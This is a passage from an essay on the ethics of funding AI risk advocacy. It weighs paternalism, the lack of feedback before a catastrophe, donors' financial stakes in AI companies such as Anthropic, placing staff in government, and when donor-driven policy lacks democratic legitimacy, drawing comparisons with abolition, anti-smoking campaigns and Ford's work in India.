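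Most AI risk funding isn't paternalistic in this sense, because stopping a company from endangering other people doesn't imply that those people can't run their own lives. Funding becomes paternalistic when funders hide their reasons, because they are then managing voters instead of trying to convince them. For example, a campaign might present safety rules as protection for jobs because its backers doubt that voters would take extinction seriously.

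People whom AI has already harmed, for example through biased decisions or loss of privacy, have the most direct complaints. Campos and Schiff think researchers who study these harms are more natural allies for AI risk funders than AI companies, but those researchers and the AI risk camp have mostly fought each other. Timnit Gebru, who left Google after a dispute over a paper on the problems of language models, criticised the 2023 call for a pause for emphasising extinction. When Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google, some of her supporters blamed him for not speaking up when she left.

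Funding such groups would bring in people who can speak from experience and who might notice when funders are wrong. It wouldn't fully answer the critics, since these people are mostly asking for something other than action on extinction risk. Funders who steered them towards that cause would risk being accused of movement capture.

### Learning before the harm arrives

AI risk funders have no past catastrophes to learn from, so they must rely on indirect signs, whereas environmental campaigners can measure water quality or count species.

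People learn little about the risk of an AI catastrophe from years without one. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% a decade, another puts it at 0.1%, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. After a decade without a catastrophe, the observer should give the first expert a 47% chance of being right, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) = 0.47. It would take more than two centuries without a catastrophe for that chance to fall below 10%. People can learn much faster from near misses and experiments, but they have to judge how well a near miss predicts a catastrophe.

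The advice to wait for public consent is weaker for AI risk. California's anti-smoking campaigners could try again after losing statewide votes, though many smokers died in the meantime. If people refuse to act on AI until they have seen a catastrophe, they may not get another chance.

This reasoning has no obvious limit. Ford's staff in India used the urgency of population growth to defend measures they admitted might seem harsh. A funder who gets little feedback is also more likely to persist with a mistake.

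Even funders with good data can miss side effects. Saunders-Hastings and Reich describe an HIV programme the Gates Foundation launched in Botswana in 2000. By 2005 AIDS deaths had fallen significantly, but maternal deaths and deaths of young children had risen. Critics suspected the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from ordinary care. An official at a partner organisation accepted that such programmes may have had a "distorting effect", but said local health care was not its purpose.

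AI risk funders may have a similar problem that is harder to measure. They train researchers, some of whom join AI companies, where they may make AI safer, more powerful or both. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that supports the field, closed one of its main programmes because it seriously doubted whether the programme had done more good than harm.

Independent judgement can partly make up for missing feedback. Coefficient Giving says that other funders could correct its blind spots, and admits that it was slow to expand technical safety research and is "playing catch-up". But its staff advise more than twenty other large donors, who may repeat its mistakes if they follow that advice.

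The lack of feedback is a good reason to fund research early, but a much weaker reason to impose rules without consent, because people can consent in advance. A legislature could decide now what a company must do if tests show that its system can escape human control, so the public would have approved the measure before anyone needed it.

### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Several of the field's main donors have invested in AI companies or helped to run them:

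- Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million.
- Dustin Moskovitz invested in the same round. He has reportedly moved a stake worth about $500 million into a non-profit vehicle, so he should not profit from it personally.
- Sam Bankman-Fried's companies put about $500 million into Anthropic. After they went bankrupt, the administrators sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.
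- Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.
- Holden Karnofsky, who directed Open Philanthropy's AI grants, married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president. He joined Anthropic himself in 2025. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that he was engaged to her and that her brother Dario worked there.

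The pledges by Anthropic's founders and staff could make such ties much more common among donors.

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had little to gain from sales of nicotine patches, but AI donors can hold stakes in AI companies that are large compared with their giving. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of shares in an AI company and gives away $50 million a year. A law that lowered the share price by 5% would cost the donor as much as a year's grants, and one that hurt the company's rivals and raised the price by 5% would gain the donor the same amount.

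Critics can therefore argue that these donors will prefer rules that large AI companies can accept. Campos and Schiff suspect that the field's close ties to the industry make it less willing to fund anything too hostile to the industry's leaders. They borrow a comparison to environmental activists who are close friends with oil executives.

Defenders can reply that the same ties have been useful. The heads of the leading companies might not have signed the 2023 statement on extinction if they had not known the people behind it. Some donors have also supported rules that would make their own investments less profitable.

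A donor's financial interest in a claim doesn't make it false. Rockefeller's wish for sober miners had no bearing on whether alcohol was ruining families. But a financial interest is a reason to look closely at proposals on which the donor's money and stated aims conflict, such as a halt to AI training or a regulator that could block a product's release. If donors who own shares in AI companies never support such proposals, critics will have good reason to suspect that the shares influence their decisions. Funders could reduce the problem by publishing their holdings and letting people with no stake in AI companies decide on grants that affect those companies.

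### What the money pays for

AI risk funders use most of the methods that earlier donors used. The methods differ in how easily the public can resist them.

| Method | An earlier example | How people can resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Studies of cigarette taxes | Ignore the results |
| Persuasion | Advertisements for same-sex marriage | Disagree |
| Lobbying | State anti-smoking coalitions | Press legislators to refuse |
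| Election spending | Gill Action's campaigns against state legislators | Vote the other way, if they know who is paying |
| Lawsuits | The NAACP's school cases | Change the law, or the constitution if the ruling rests on it |
| Staff in government | Ford's consultants in India's health ministry | Very little, unless someone discloses the arrangement |

Lawsuits seem to have been a small part of AI risk funding, and placing staff has been more important. Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, was paying for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Coefficient Giving says graduates of training programmes it supports now work in the US government, the United Nations and the UK's institute.

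Governments need people who understand AI, and they often can't match what companies pay. Without outside help, officials might depend on the industry for advice. But an official whose salary comes from a donor may hesitate to recommend something the donor dislikes, even if nobody asks for a favour. Training people who then compete for ordinary government jobs raises much less concern than paying them while they work there.

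Campos and Schiff think the AI risk field could learn from movements with more public support. They describe Henry Spira, an animal-welfare campaigner with little money who threatened companies' reputations through advertisements and demonstrations while talking regularly to their staff about what the companies could change. AI risk groups had mostly limited themselves to such talks. Campos and Schiff also mention the "radical flank effect", in which radical activists make companies more willing to negotiate with moderates, but note that researchers have found it can help or harm a movement.

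The earlier cases support some of this advice. The NAACP's members kept its legal campaign going after the Garland Fund closed, while many anti-smoking coalitions faded once their grants ended. A field with many small donors would also have suffered less when Bankman-Fried's money disappeared. Protest is riskier, because people can support a cause and still object to the protesters. In 1961 most Americans supported desegregated buses but disapproved of the Freedom Riders.

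More donors would not necessarily make the field more democratic. In giving circles, middle-class donors pool their money and choose causes together. Lechterman quotes Saunders-Hastings's description of these circles as "highly deliberative aristocratic" bodies. The donors are equal among themselves, but the people their choices affect still have no vote.

### Four claims about AI risk funding

*Donors may fund research on a risk that the public ranks low.* The record supports this, since private gifts helped establish that smoking causes cancer and people remained free to ignore the finding. Donors should publish the results, including unwelcome ones, and disclose their investments. They should also ask whether the research will speed up the technology they fear, a risk that research on smoking did not carry.

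Donors may try to persuade the public even when most people disagree with them, since the public still decides. The British abolitionists, who published their subscribers' names, are the best model. AI campaigns that conceal their donors fall short of that standard, as would a campaign that relied on arguments its backers didn't believe.

The precedents give AI risk funders little justification for seeking binding policy without majority support. Abolition and *Brown* rested on the rights of people whom states had shut out of politics. Most Americans whom AI endangers can vote, although foreigners and future generations can't. Prohibition and Measure 110 show that a law can fare badly when its support is shallow, even after it has won a vote.

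A donor may still lobby for an unpopular bill, because elected politicians can reject it. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The case against donors is much stronger if they try to bypass elected politicians, for instance by relying on officials they pay.

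For now, funders can pursue safety standards with the public's backing. Acting ahead of public opinion becomes a serious problem if they want a complete halt, which most Americans do not yet favour. If a government had strong evidence of immediate danger, it might have to act before a majority agreed, but that decision would belong to the government.

Nothing in the record supports the idea that opposition proves donors have foresight, and AI risk funders no longer face much opposition to their general aim. Coefficient Giving makes the more modest claim that it worked on AI safety "long before it was widely recognized as a global priority". That is true, and it was probably useful to have trained researchers in place when governments became interested. But it shows only that the organisation was early, and a donor can be early and wrong, as Mary Harriman was about eugenics.
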